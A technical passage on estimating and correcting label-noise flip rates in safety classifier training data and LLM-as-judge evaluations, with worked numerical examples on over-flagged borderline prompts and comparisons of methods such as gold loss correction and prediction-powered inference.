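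Revision is unlikely to repair the two-group error. A model can reproduce all three noisy posteriors in that example (0.05, 0.65 and 0.98) when α is 0.05. If α is 0.20, the model's predicted chance of an "unsafe" label cannot fall below 0.20, so it fits the clear safe prompts badly. Choosing T by its fit to the noisy labels would therefore favour the wrong α, 0.05.

### Confident learning

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) counts likely label errors across the dataset. The developer first obtains a prediction for each prompt from a model that did not train on that prompt. The threshold for each class is the average predicted probability of that label among the prompts that carry it. The method treats a prompt as truly safe or truly unsafe if its predicted probability of that label reaches the label's threshold, and excludes prompts that reach neither threshold. The developer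 tabulates the recorded labels against these inferred classes, scales the counts to match the number of recorded labels of each kind in the full dataset, and calculates α and β from the result.

In the running example, the method returns the correct flip rates of 0.20 and 0.02 if the noise is uniform and the model has learned the noisy posterior exactly. The thresholds are then about 0.795 for "safe" and 0.63 for "unsafe". Plainly safe prompts have a 0.80 chance of a "safe" label, so they narrowly pass the "safe" threshold.

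In the two-group version, the thresholds rise to 0.88 and 0.78. A borderline prompt has a 0.35 chance of a "safe" label and a 0.65 chance of an "unsafe" one, so it reaches neither threshold. All 2,000 borderline prompts are therefore excluded, along with 1,300 of the 1,600 false alarms. The final scaling restores the totals as though the excluded prompts resembled the remaining ones, which gives an α of about 0.07 and a 31% share of unsafe prompts.

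### Agreement between near neighbours

The methods described so far need a model that has learned the noisy posterior well, and anchor points also use only a small part of the data. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) avoid both limits in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*. (This is a different Zhu from the one who argued for ignoring the noise.) They assume that an example and its two nearest neighbours belong to the same true class, though nobody has to know which class it is. They call this condition *clusterability*. The nearest neighbours are those with the closest representations, the lists of numbers a network uses to encode each example.

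If the noise is class-conditional and the three labels err independently, their agreement reveals the rates. Let π be the share of truly unsafe prompts. The chances that one, two or all three labels in such a group are "unsafe" are:

P(one given label) = (1 − π)α + π(1 − β)

P(two given labels) = (1 − π)α² + π(1 − β)²

P(all three) = (1 − π)α³ + π(1 − β)³

The developer can find the left-hand sides by counting, which leaves three equations with three unknowns. In the running example with uniform noise, the left-hand sides are 0.356, 0.224 and 0.195. The equations have two solutions, the correct one and one in which the two classes are swapped. Zhu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, for any number of classes, if T has an inverse and the correct label is the most likely one for every class. For safe and unsafe labels, the second condition means that α and β are both below one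 half. In practice, the researchers look for the T and class shares that best match all the observed patterns of agreement.

They tested the estimator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with labels from paid annotators. The estimated matrix had an error of 0.097. Elsewhere in the paper, they measure error by adding the absolute errors in each row and averaging over the rows. If 0.097 is the same measure, an equal error for safe and unsafe labels would mean that the estimates of α and β were off by about five percentage points on average. Forward correction with the estimated matrix reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for Patrini and colleagues' version and 83.5% without correction.

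Clusterability depends on the network's representations. When the network was trained on clean labels, 99.99% of the groups in CIFAR-10 contained only one class. The share fell to about 88% when the training labels had 20% input-dependent noise, and to about 79% with 40%.

Prompts are harder, because a harmful request and its harmless look-alike can share most of their words. A question about obtaining an official bank statement and one about obtaining a fake one would probably be close neighbours. If a labeler correctly passes the first and flags the second, the equations attribute the disagreement to error. Suppose the noise is uniform, but one in five neighbours of an unsafe prompt is a harmless look-alike, and correspondingly one in twenty neighbours of a safe prompt is harmful. Solving the three equations gives an α of 0.19 and a β of 0.21, although the true miss rate is 0.02. With those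 rates the corrected cut-off would be 0.49 instead of 0.50, so the correction would block a little more safe text.

Zhu and colleagues consider this possibility in an appendix. If neighbours fall into each wrong class with the same small probability e, they expect the error to stay within about e. That error is small when e is 1%, but e may be much larger in datasets designed to include harmless look-alikes.

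The method also fails when neighbours share a class but their errors are not independent. Safe prompts with the same alarming verb are likely to be neighbours, and a labeler who reacts to the verb will flag them together. If every prompt in the two-group example has neighbours from its own group, the equations give an α of 0.07, a β of 0.12 and a 35% share of unsafe prompts. Neighbouring borderline prompts often share the label "unsafe", so the solution counts most of them as unsafe.

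Zhu and colleagues also propose estimating a separate T for each neighbourhood, which could in principle give borderline prompts their own rates. On the human-labelled photographs, 300 local matrices had an average error of 0.110, only slightly worse than the single global matrix. But the uniqueness theorem still requires the correct label to be the most likely one, which it isn't when α is 0.65. If a neighbourhood contained only safe borderline prompts, 65% of them labelled "unsafe", the method would treat them as unsafe prompts with a miss rate of 35%.

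Developers now use the estimator on judgements by language models, including safety labels. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score about 300,000 training examples for quality from 0 to 5. They estimated a six-by-six T from agreement between neighbours and used it to find and change doubtful scores. They describe the corrected scores as estimates for dividing up the data, not verified ground truth. Without reference scores, they could not measure the error in T. Topic-related bias in the scoring model could also have affected neighbouring examples in the same way.

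### Agreement between annotators

When a prompt has several labels, they all share the same true class, so there is no need to assume that neighbouring examples do. In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues estimate T from how often pairs of annotators give each combination of labels. They assume that annotators err independently given the true class, that all annotators have the same T, that T is symmetric, and that the true class shares are known. With two classes, their main formula requires α to equal β and half the examples to be unsafe.

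A project that has kept only its annotators' kappa score can estimate their error rate with a formula from Bucarelli and colleagues. For two equally common classes, the error rate is ½(1 − √κ), so a kappa of 0.55 implies a rate of 13% in each direction.

The symmetry assumption rules out labels that lean towards "unsafe". Two independent annotators with the rates of the running example would have a kappa of about 0.42. From that kappa, the formula would estimate an error rate of 17% in both directions, when the true rates are 20% and 2%. Equal rates leave the cut-off at 0.50, so the correction would not reduce the lean. Bucarelli and colleagues prove that their estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples, but only under their assumptions. They also outline a version in which each annotator has a different T, but each matrix must still be symmetric, and they warn that the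 calculation becomes more sensitive to noise.

If three annotators have the same flip rates, the developer doesn't need the symmetry assumption, because their labels satisfy the three equations from the previous method, which allow α and β to differ. In 1979, Dawid and Skene described a more general approach that gives each annotator a separate matrix and alternates between estimating the true classes and estimating the matrices. A developer who can recognise borderline prompts could also solve the three equations for those prompts alone. If they include both safe and unsafe prompts and the annotators err independently on them, the solution includes an α of 0.65. The developer only has to assume that unsafe prompts are flagged more often than safe ones.

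It is hard to ensure that annotators' errors are independent. Suppose three annotators follow the same cautious guideline and flag all 2,000 borderline prompts, but make no other mistakes. They agree on every prompt, so kappa is 1 and the estimated error rate is zero, although the true α is 25%. Measuring agreement reveals only the errors that annotators do not share, and a common guideline or common training can produce shared errors. Several language models used as judges may have the same problem.

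Milder shared bias is also hard to detect. If three annotators flag prompts at the two-group rates, pooling all the prompts gives the same wrong estimates as pooling neighbours did, an α of 0.07 and a β of 0.12. A fourth annotator would allow a check, because the fitted rates predict that all four will say "unsafe" on 21.5% of prompts. The actual figure would be 22.0%, but with 10,000 prompts, chance alone could produce a gap that small.

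### When labelers miss almost no harm

A very cautious labeler may have a miss rate close to zero, which simplifies the problem. If β is 0 in the running example, all 6,400 "safe" labels are correct, and the 3,600 "unsafe" labels are a mixture of 2,000 real harms and 1,600 false alarms. The developer can then find α by estimating the *mixture proportion*, the share of "unsafe" labels that are wrong. Here that share is 44%, or 1,600 labels, so α is 1,600 / (6,400 + 1,600), or 0.20.

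Under class-conditional noise, the prompts labelled "safe" are a fair sample of all safe text, so the developer can use them to estimate how many "unsafe" labels are false alarms. Suppose 10% of the prompts labelled "safe" are ordinary cooking questions, and so are 4.4% of those labelled "unsafe". If no cooking question is harmful, all of that 4.4% comes from false alarms, which therefore make up 4.4/10, or 44%, of the "unsafe" labels. If some cooking questions are harmful, such as those about poisoning a guest, the true share is lower. Each kind of text therefore gives an upper limit on the share of false alarms, and the kind with the lowest ratio gives the tightest limit.

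The tightest limit equals the true share only if the distribution of truly unsafe text does not contain a fixed proportion of the distribution of safe text, a condition that Scott and his co-authors call *irreducibility*. If one tenth of the unsafe text had the same mix of topics and wording as safe text, the labels would fit a false-alarm share of 50% as well as the true 44%. Irreducibility holds if some kinds of text are common among safe prompts and vanishingly rare among unsafe ones. It is weaker than the anchor-point assumption, because the chance of harm only has to come arbitrarily close to zero, not reach it. Irreducibility makes the share identifiable but does not guarantee that an estimate will converge quickly. Scott's *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation* (2015) proves a rate under a further assumption.

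Irreducibility is plausible for a broad sample of chatbot requests, which includes many requests for recipes and spelling help. It is more doubtful for a dataset in which every safe prompt resembles a harmful one by design.

Even when irreducibility holds, uneven noise can make the false alarms a different mix of prompts from those labelled "safe". In the two-group example with β at 0, borderline prompts make up 25% of safe text, but only 11% of the prompts labelled "safe" and 81% of the false alarms. Clear safe prompts make up 89% of the "safe" labels and 8.3% of the "unsafe" ones. Dividing 8.3% by 89% gives an estimate that 9% of the "unsafe" labels are false alarms, when the true share is 44%, and the estimate of α is again 0.05.

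With one label per prompt, a better estimator could not remove this error. The same labels would appear if about 63% of the borderline prompts were harmful and the labeler flagged 5% of all safe prompts and missed no harmful ones. To find out which is true, someone has to read a sample of the borderline prompts and judge them carefully.

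## Estimating the flip rates from a small verified set, and how large it must be

A developer who pays reviewers to verify some prompts can measure the flip rates instead of inferring them. The simplest method is counting. Among the prompts that the reviewers find safe, the share with a recorded "unsafe" label estimates α. Among those they find unsafe, the share with a recorded "safe" label estimates β. If the reviewers check 300 randomly chosen prompts from the running example, they will find about 240 safe ones. About 48 of these will have an "unsafe" label, so the estimate of α is 0.20.

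### Gold loss correction

Counting only works if every gold example also has a noisy label. Often it doesn't, for example when an expert panel wrote and judged its own test prompts, which the cautious labeler never saw. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, introduced gold loss correction (GLC), which replaces the missing noisy labels with predictions. It has three steps:

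1. Train a network on the noisy labels with the ordinary loss, so that it predicts which label the labeler would record for a given text.
2. Run this network on the safe gold examples and average its predicted probability of an "unsafe" label. The average is the estimate of α. The average probability of a "safe" label on the unsafe gold examples is the estimate of β.
3. Train a new network on both sets together. Use forward correction with the estimated rates on the noisy examples, and the ordinary loss on the gold examples.

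The second step works because α is the average chance of an "unsafe" label over all safe text. In the two-group version of the running example, a quarter of the safe gold examples would be borderline, with a predicted chance of 0.65, and the rest would have a predicted chance of 0.05. The average is 0.20, which is the correct overall rate. Anchor points gave 0.05 because they use only the texts that the network scores as safest.

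GLC averages the first network's probabilities on the gold examples. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried counting the network's most likely label for each example, but found this estimate highly biased. In the running example with uniform noise, "safe" is the most likely label for every safe prompt, so counting would estimate α as zero.

Averaging the network's probabilities can also be more precise than counting recorded labels, because each recorded label is partly random and the predicted probability leaves out that randomness. In the two-group example, a perfect network would need 104 safe gold examples to estimate α as precisely as counting does with 246. But any error in the network's probabilities carries over into the estimate. If an overconfident network predicts 0.10 for prompts that the labeler flags 20% of the time, the estimate of α is 0.10. Hendrycks and colleagues found their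 networks overconfident, though recalibrating them did not change the final accuracy in the one setting they tested. A developer can check the estimated rates against the noisy labels, since (1 − π)α + π(1 − β) should equal the share labelled "unsafe", where π is the share of truly unsafe prompts.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that training directly on the gold examples lets GLC handle some input-dependent noise, but they attribute most of GLC's benefit to the estimate of T. A small gold set has little influence on its own. In the two-group example, forward correction with the average rates gives safe borderline prompts a 58% chance of being harmful. If the network treats all these prompts alike, adding 60 borderline gold examples to the 2,000 noisy ones lowers that figure only to 55%. Repeating each gold example ten times would lower it to 38%, so the prompts would pass at a cut-off of 0.50.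 Hendrycks and colleagues repeated gold examples in one of their experiments and found that it helped.

### Two assumptions that are easy to confuse

The second and third steps of GLC rest on different assumptions. Estimating T assumes that the noisy label is independent of the true label *given the text*, so once the text is known, the true label doesn't change the chance of an "unsafe" label. Forward correction assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that the noisy label is independent of the text *given the true label*.

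A labeler that sees only the text meets the first assumption, because its label for an ambiguous prompt cannot depend on what a panel will later decide. It usually breaks the second assumption, because it reacts to wording. Most real harm labelers, including annotators, classifiers and language-model judges, see only the text. An exception is a labeler that sees more than the trained model will, such as the earlier turns of a conversation.

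Researchers who inject noise into a clean dataset create the opposite situation. They flip each true label with a fixed probability, which satisfies the assumption behind forward correction but can bias the GLC estimate. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts in the running example are ambiguous, and a careful panel would find each of them unsafe with a probability of 40%. With injected noise, the 600 that turn out safe have a 20% chance of an "unsafe" label, and the 400 that turn out unsafe have a 98% chance. The network can't separate the two groups, so it predicts 51% for all 1,000. GLC then estimates α as 0.22 and β as 0.11, whereas counting recorded labels gives the true rates of 0.20 and 0.02. With the GLC estimates, the corrected cut-off would be 0.555 instead of 0.59.

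When the labeler sees only the text, correction can go wrong even if the flip-rate estimate is sound. If a cautious labeler flags 90% of ambiguous texts like these, forward correction gives them a 90% chance of being harmful, when the panel would say 40%.

Both assumptions can hold only if each text certainly belongs to one class or the labels carry no information. For an ambiguous text, the first assumption requires an "unsafe" label to be equally likely whether the text is truly safe or truly unsafe, while the second requires its probability to be α if the text is truly safe and 1 − β if it is truly unsafe. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that their assumption always holds when each text has one certain label, which they note is approximately true of many of their datasets. This condition is least true of borderline prompts on which careful judges disagree.

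### How many gold labels counting needs

Estimating a flip rate r by counting, to within a margin of d with 95% confidence, takes about 1.96² × r(1 − r)/d² verified examples of the relevant class. The table applies this formula to the running example, in which 80% of prompts are safe and 20% are unsafe. In the two-group version, safe borderline prompts make up 20% of all prompts.

| Rate | Value | Margin | Verified examples of that kind | Random gold labels needed to find them |
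|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, all safe prompts | 0.20 | ±5 points | 246 | about 310 |
| α, all safe prompts | 0.20 | ±2 points | about 1,540 | about 1,920 |
| α, safe borderline prompts | 0.65 | ±5 points | 350 | about 1,750 |
| β, all unsafe prompts | 0.02 | ±2 points | about 190 | about 950 |

With 300 random gold labels, the developer would know the overall α to within about 5 points. Only about 60 of the 300 would be safe borderline prompts, so the developer would know α for that group only to within 12 points. Another 60 or so would be unsafe. If the true miss rate is 2%, there is a 30% chance that none of these has a "safe" label. The estimate of β would then be zero, although the data would still be compatible with a β of almost 5%.

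Whether a 5-point margin is good enough depends on how the developer uses the rates. The corrected cut-off is (1 + α − β)/2, so a 5-point error in α moves it by only 2.5 points. The filter would apply a clean cut-off of 0.47 or 0.53 instead of 0.50, and few prompts are likely to fall in that gap.

Stricter filters need more accurate estimates of α. Suppose a filter is meant to block any prompt with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If α is estimated at 0.25, the filter actually blocks prompts above 16%, and if it is estimated at 0.15, the filter blocks prompts above 4%.

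The same errors do more damage in the borderline group, because 1 − α − β is only 0.33 there. An error of 12 points in α, typical with 60 examples, could move an intended clean cut-off of 0.50 to anywhere from 0.32 to 0.68. Plainly safe borderline prompts would still pass, so even this rough estimate removes the worst over-blocking at an ordinary cut-off. At a strict cut-off of 0.10, however, estimating α as 0.60 instead of 0.65 would block every prompt in the group. To avoid this, the estimate must be no more than about 3.7 points too low, which requires around 650 verified safe borderline prompts if the developer estimates α by counting.

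### Which examples to verify

Drawing gold examples at random gives correct overall rates without any adjustment, but most of the examples will be easy prompts. Developers who worry about over-refusal may prefer to verify only borderline prompts. That sample gives the right α for the borderline group, but one that is far too high for text as a whole. In the two-group example, using 0.65 as the overall α would raise the cut-off to 0.815, and prompts outside the borderline group would pass with up to an 82% chance of being harmful. One warning sign is that the implied share of unsafe prompts, (0.356 − 0.65)/0.33, is negative.

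A mixed sample has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the developer verifies 200 of the 2,000 safe borderline prompts and 200 of the 6,000 clear ones. The labeler will have flagged about 130 of the first and 10 of the second, so the raw α is 140/400, or 0.35. The solution is to weight each gold example by the number of prompts it stands for, which is one divided by its chance of selection. Each borderline example counts 10 times and each clear one 30 times:

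(130 × 10 + 10 × 30) / (200 × 10 + 200 × 30) = 1,600 / 8,000 = 0.20

The weighted estimate has a margin of 2.8 points, compared with 3.9 points for 400 safe prompts drawn at random, and the same sample provides a separate α for each group. Every prompt must have some chance of being chosen, and the developer has to record that chance when drawing the sample. The developer also has to sort prompts into groups before anyone knows which are safe, so some reviews will go to unsafe prompts that resemble safe ones.

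*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's confidence to choose which texts humans check. The model labels every text and estimates the probability that its label is correct. As human labels arrive, a second model learns to predict the labeling error from that confidence. The chance that a human checks a text is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. For safe prompts, the expected squared error is the over-flagging rate. In the two-group example, an accurate error model would make a safe borderline prompt 3.6 times as likely to be checked as a clear one.

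In tests on politeness, stance on global warming and political bias, this reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25% in each setting. The gain depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. If a cautious judge assigns high confidence to its false alarms, reviewers will rarely see them, and the few they see will have very large weights. The estimate remains unbiased, but its margin of error grows.

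When the labeler rarely misses harm, verifying only the prompts labelled "unsafe" is much more efficient. In the running example, reviewers would find that about 45% of these prompts are safe. Treating every "safe" label as correct then gives an α of 0.199. About 50 reviews are enough to estimate α to within 5 points, because the developer already knows how many prompts have each label and only needs to learn what share of the "unsafe" labels are wrong.

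Within the borderline group, the reduction in the number of prompts to verify can be even greater. Suppose the group contains 2,000 safe and 500 unsafe prompts, and the labeler flags 1,790 of the 2,500. Verifying 30 of the flagged prompts would then give the group's α to within about 5 points, whereas counting takes 350 safe examples. But this sample doesn't measure β, so the developer still needs to check some "safe" labels, especially in the borderline group.

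Counting prompts as if they were a random sample is a mistake when they were chosen by their recorded label. In the running example, a gold set with 150 flagged and 150 unflagged prompts would give a raw α of 0.31. Weighting each prompt by the number of prompts it represents brings the estimate back to 0.20.

### When the gold labels are wrong

These calculations assume that the reviewers are always right. If they wrongly mark 5% of safe prompts as unsafe, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the recorded labels, the estimate of α stays at 0.20, but the estimate of β rises from 0.02 to 0.15. This happens because safe prompts outnumber unsafe ones, and most of the misjudged safe prompts have "safe" labels that look like missed harms. The corrected cut-off then falls from 0.59 to 0.525, which undoes most of the correction.

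*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct this kind of error when the reviewers' error rates are known. The method inverts a second matrix, which gives the reviewers' error rates as T gives the labeler's. It assumes that the reviewers and the labeler make errors independently given the true label. Any uncertainty in the reviewers' error rates carries over to the final estimate.

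Independence is doubtful if the reviewers are cautious in the same way as the labeler. Suppose they wrongly confirm half of the 1,300 false alarms in the borderline group of the two-group example. The measured α for that group then falls from 0.65 to 0.48, and the overall α from 0.20 to 0.13. Even with separate rates for the group, forward correction would give its safe prompts a 34% chance of being harmful. A larger gold set with the same bias would only make the wrong rate look more precise. Reviewers who cannot see the recorded labels are at least less likely to defer to them.

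### Correcting the rates that language-model judges report

Much of the recent work on small gold sets aims only to estimate a proportion, not to train a filter. Developers use a language model to judge thousands of replies and want to know what share is truly unsafe, or truly correct. Rogan and Gladen published the classic solution in 1978, a formula for imperfect screening tests. The same formula recovered the true share of unsafe prompts in the running example.

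Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language-model judges and add a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in the flip rates as well as in the judge's verdicts. For harm labels, the variance of the estimated unsafe share π is approximately

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − π)² α(1 − α)/m₀ + π² β(1 − β)/m₁] / (1 − α − β)²

where s is the share that the judge flags among n replies, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe gold examples. More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term. In one simulation, with 1,000 verdicts and 200 gold labels, 95% intervals built this way contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals that took the judge's verdicts at face value almost never did.

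Lee and colleagues report that about 200 gold labels can produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected share in their example is exactly zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off at zero. In the running example, the same width requires about 330 random gold labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) instead corrects the judge's average without estimating flip rates. In the running example, the judge flags 35.6% of the gold examples when only 20% are unsafe, so PPI subtracts 15.6 points from the share flagged in the large set. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the unsafe share in the gold set and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rates in the two sets, using a smaller fraction when the judge is less reliable.

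*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and gives formulas for their variance. The table applies the formulas to the running example, with 300 randomly chosen prompts that have gold labels and 10,000 others labelled only by the judge.

| Method | 95% margin on the unsafe share | Gold labels alone that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
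| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.4 points | 210 |
| Gold labels only | ±4.5 points | 300 |
| PPI | ±4.3 points | 328 |
| PPI++ or maximum likelihood | ±3.5 points | 510 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is worse here than one that ignores the judge. It uses the gold set only to estimate the flip rates, and discards the direct evidence that 60 of the 300 gold prompts are unsafe. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI always has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. For two-class labels, optimally tuned PPI++ and maximum likelihood both reach the lowest variance possible.

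Maximum likelihood is also useful for loss correction because it estimates both flip rates and the unsafe share. It picks the three values that best fit the gold examples and the judge's other verdicts together. With 300 random gold labels, this reduces the margin on α from about 5.1 points to 3.4.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate beats gold labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on both classes, it needs an accuracy of at least 85%, and at least 89% when 20% of the replies are unsafe. They report on their conference poster that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, was accurate enough. PPI++ with a well-chosen fraction can still extract some information from these judges.

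For PPI, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 random human labels per condition. This is the minimum for using the method at all. In the running example, 30 labels would leave a margin of error of about 11 points on the unsafe share, and 100 would leave about 6. The paper also recommends discarding or improving the judge if its squared correlation with the human labels is below 0.2 (the noisy labels in the running example reach 0.42), and tuning the judge's prompt on separate data, since a judge tuned on the gold set will look more accurate than it is.

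When gold labels are this scarce, accepting a little bias can be worthwhile. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) constrain the flip rates in a maximum likelihood fit. They use the gold set to calculate a 75% credible interval for each flip rate, a range that contains the rate with 75% probability given the data, and require the fitted rate to stay inside it. With 48 false alarms among 240 safe gold prompts, α would have to lie between about 0.17 and 0.23.

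Such limits prevent implausible estimates, but they introduce bias when the true rate lies outside them, which should happen about a quarter of the time for each rate. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case in which the developer fixes both rates at slightly wrong values, and found that more data does not remove the bias. When 20% of replies are unsafe, an error in α causes four times as much bias as an equal error in β.

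On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the method estimated how often a small chatbot gave unsafe replies, with a mean squared error about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. A version with separate flip rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered the error by more than 30% when gold labels were scarce, roughly the same effect as having 40% more gold labels. On Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments, the reductions were up to 9% and 23% respectively. On both datasets, allowing the error rates to vary helped more than limiting them.

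### When the text changes after calibration

Developers often reuse a gold set on data from a different population than the one it was drawn from. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) points out that each correction is then unbiased only if a particular quantity is the same in both populations. Rogan–Gladen requires the same flip rates, and PPI requires the same average excess of the judge's flags over true harms.

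The table shows what happens in the two-group example if a developer measures everything on the original prompts and applies the results to two new populations. In the first, the unsafe share falls to 10% and nothing else changes. In the second, the unsafe share stays at 20%, but half of the safe prompts are borderline instead of a quarter. For simplicity, none of the unsafe prompts are borderline.

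| Method | True share 10%, same kinds of safe text | True share 20%, more borderline text |
|---|---|---|
| PPI | 12% | 32% |
| Rogan–Gladen, one α | 10% | 35% |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate α for each group | 10% | 20% |

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen because it is robust to the first kind of change, which they confirmed in simulations. But it doesn't protect against the second, because the average α has risen from 0.20 to 0.35. Their proposed extension corrects each kind of text separately and then averages the results. It handles both changes as long as the flip rates within each kind of text stay the same.

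A change of chatbot can have the same effect as a change of prompts. The judge that Lin and colleagues studied, for example, would have a higher α for a chatbot whose refusals often stay on the dangerous topic. Suppose two chatbots both give unsafe replies 20% of the time, but the judge's α is 0.20 for the first and 0.30 for the second. Correcting both with an α of 0.20 would give the second chatbot an estimated unsafe share of 30%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that even moderate differences like this materially distort estimates, and distort comparisons between models more than estimates for a single model.

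*Multicalibration* extends calibration from separate groups to many overlapping ones. A model is multicalibrated if its predicted probabilities match the true frequencies within every group on a chosen list. Changing the mix of these groups then does not by itself bias its average prediction. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation* (2026) applied the method to employment rates across US states and to a language model's labels for political texts from four countries, and the method substantially reduced bias in both.

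Multicalibration requires the relation between the features and the true class to stay the same. In the first column of the table, calibrating "safe" and "unsafe" labels within each group would give 12% instead of the correct 10%, because the chance that a flagged prompt is truly harmful has fallen. In the second column it would give 19%, close to the correct 20%. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation* recommends calibration data that covers the main features on which future populations may differ. For harm labels, these features include how closely safe text resembles harmful text, so a gold set with few borderline prompts is a poor basis for correcting labels on a population that has many.

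## Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

To measure how much damage a correction repairs, researchers take a dataset whose labels they trust, flip some of the labels at rates they choose, train on the result and test on labels they left unchanged. Since they know the true T, they can run the correction once with it and once with an estimate. The difference between the two test results shows how much damage is due to errors in estimating T, and any damage that remains with the true T has some other cause.

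These experiments favour the correction methods because the injected noise is usually class-conditional, the kind the methods assume. Most of them provide little evidence about errors that cluster on borderline text. The first two sets of experiments below date from 2016 and 2018 and mostly used small networks trained from scratch. Their accuracies are long out of date, but the comparisons between methods still help to show when correction helps.

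### Correcting with true and with estimated rates

The closest match to conservatively biased labels is the test by Patrini and colleagues on film reviews from IMDB. They used flip rates of 5% in one direction and either 10% or 40% in the other. They also flipped labels between similar classes, such as truck and automobile, in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels. For the photographs, the flip rate applies only to the corrupted classes.

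| Data and flip rates | No correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 5% and 10% | 85.0% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Film reviews, 5% and 40% | 58.1% | 82.1% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 89.0% | 84.4% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 53.6% | 74.3% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 63.5% | 53.8% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 17.1% | 36.8% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

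On the reviews, correction gained less than one point at the lower flip rate and more than 20 at the higher one. Both rates are below one half and the reviews are strongly positive or negative, so plain training would have needed no correction if the data had been unlimited. With limited data, a network can misclassify a review by slightly underestimating the chance that its label is correct. For a review from the class with 40% flips, that chance is 60%, only 10 points above the usual 50% cut-off. Correction puts the cut-off midway between the two classes, which leaves a margin of 27.5 points on either side.

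By the same measure, plainly safe prompts in the running example are 30 points from the usual cut-off and 39 from the corrected one. The gain on these prompts would probably be closer to the gain in the milder test.

Backward correction did worse than no correction on both sets of photographs at a flip rate of 20%, even with the true T. With the true T, forward correction did better than backward correction in every row except the second. The photograph results come from single runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

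Estimating T from anchor points reduced accuracy only slightly at the lower flip rates, except on CIFAR-100, and much more at the higher ones. Patrini and colleagues report a median loss of 10 points. In the last row, estimation eliminated the entire benefit of correction, which they attribute to heavy noise combined with only 500 images per class.

### Text with a small gold set

Hendrycks and colleagues tested gold loss correction, which estimates T using gold examples, on IMDB and on SST, a set of single-sentence film reviews. With 5% of the labels trusted, the gold sets contained 1,250 IMDB reviews and about 390 SST reviews. They repeated each test at 11 noise strengths from 0 to 100% and reported the area under the error curve, which is roughly the average test error across the strengths.

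The experiments used two kinds of label noise. "Flip" noise changes each label to the other class with a probability from 0 to 100%. "Uniform" noise replaces a share of the labels with random ones. With two classes, half of these random labels are right by chance, so the flip rate ranges only from 0 to 50%.

| Data and range of flip rates | Gold labels alone | No correction | Forward, no gold labels | GLC |
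|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 0 to 100% | 45.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 24.9 |
| IMDB, 0 to 100% | 36.9 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 25.2 |
| SST, 0 to 50% | 45.4 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 24.2 |
| IMDB, 0 to 50% | 36.9 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 25.0 |

GLC appears to halve the error in the first two rows mostly because of the range of flip rates tested. Above a flip rate of 50%, most labels are wrong, and a network trained on them without correction gets most reviews wrong too. Its error at a flip rate of 80% is roughly 100% minus its error at 20%, so its average over the full range is near 50%, however well it handles moderate noise. Forward correction without gold labels has the same handicap, because it assumes that the most confidently predicted labels are right. GLC can use the gold labels to detect that the noisy ones are reversed, but reversal is hardly a problem with harm labels.

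The last two rows are the fairer comparison. In them, GLC beat uncorrected training by 3.3 points on SST and 1.7 on IMDB, although these averages still include flip rates close to 50%. The two classes have equal flip rates in all four rows, so the ideal cut-off stays at 0.50. The tests therefore show that GLC works on noisy two-class text, but not whether it corrects a lean towards one class.

The noisy labels helped most when gold labels were scarce. In the SST test with flip rates up to 50%, GLC beat training on the gold labels alone by 21 points when 5% of the labels were gold, and by 4 points when 25% were. On IMDB, the advantage fell from 12 points to 3.5.

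Another comparison supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that most of GLC's benefit comes from its estimate of T. They trained forward correction directly on the gold reviews but kept the T estimated from anchor points. With 5% gold and flip rates up to 50%, training on the gold reviews changed the error by at most 0.3 points on either dataset.

In a test on CIFAR-100 with flip noise and 25 gold images per class, replacing that estimate with the true T improved the area by only 0.96 points. So a modest gold set can nearly remove the bottleneck that Patrini and colleagues found, at least when the noise is class-conditional.

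A gold set can also be too small to help. On photographs of house numbers with uniform noise, GLC with 1% gold labels had an area of 28.1, worse than the 25.5 for uncorrected training. With 5% gold labels, the area fell to 2.8.

### Labels from a weaker classifier

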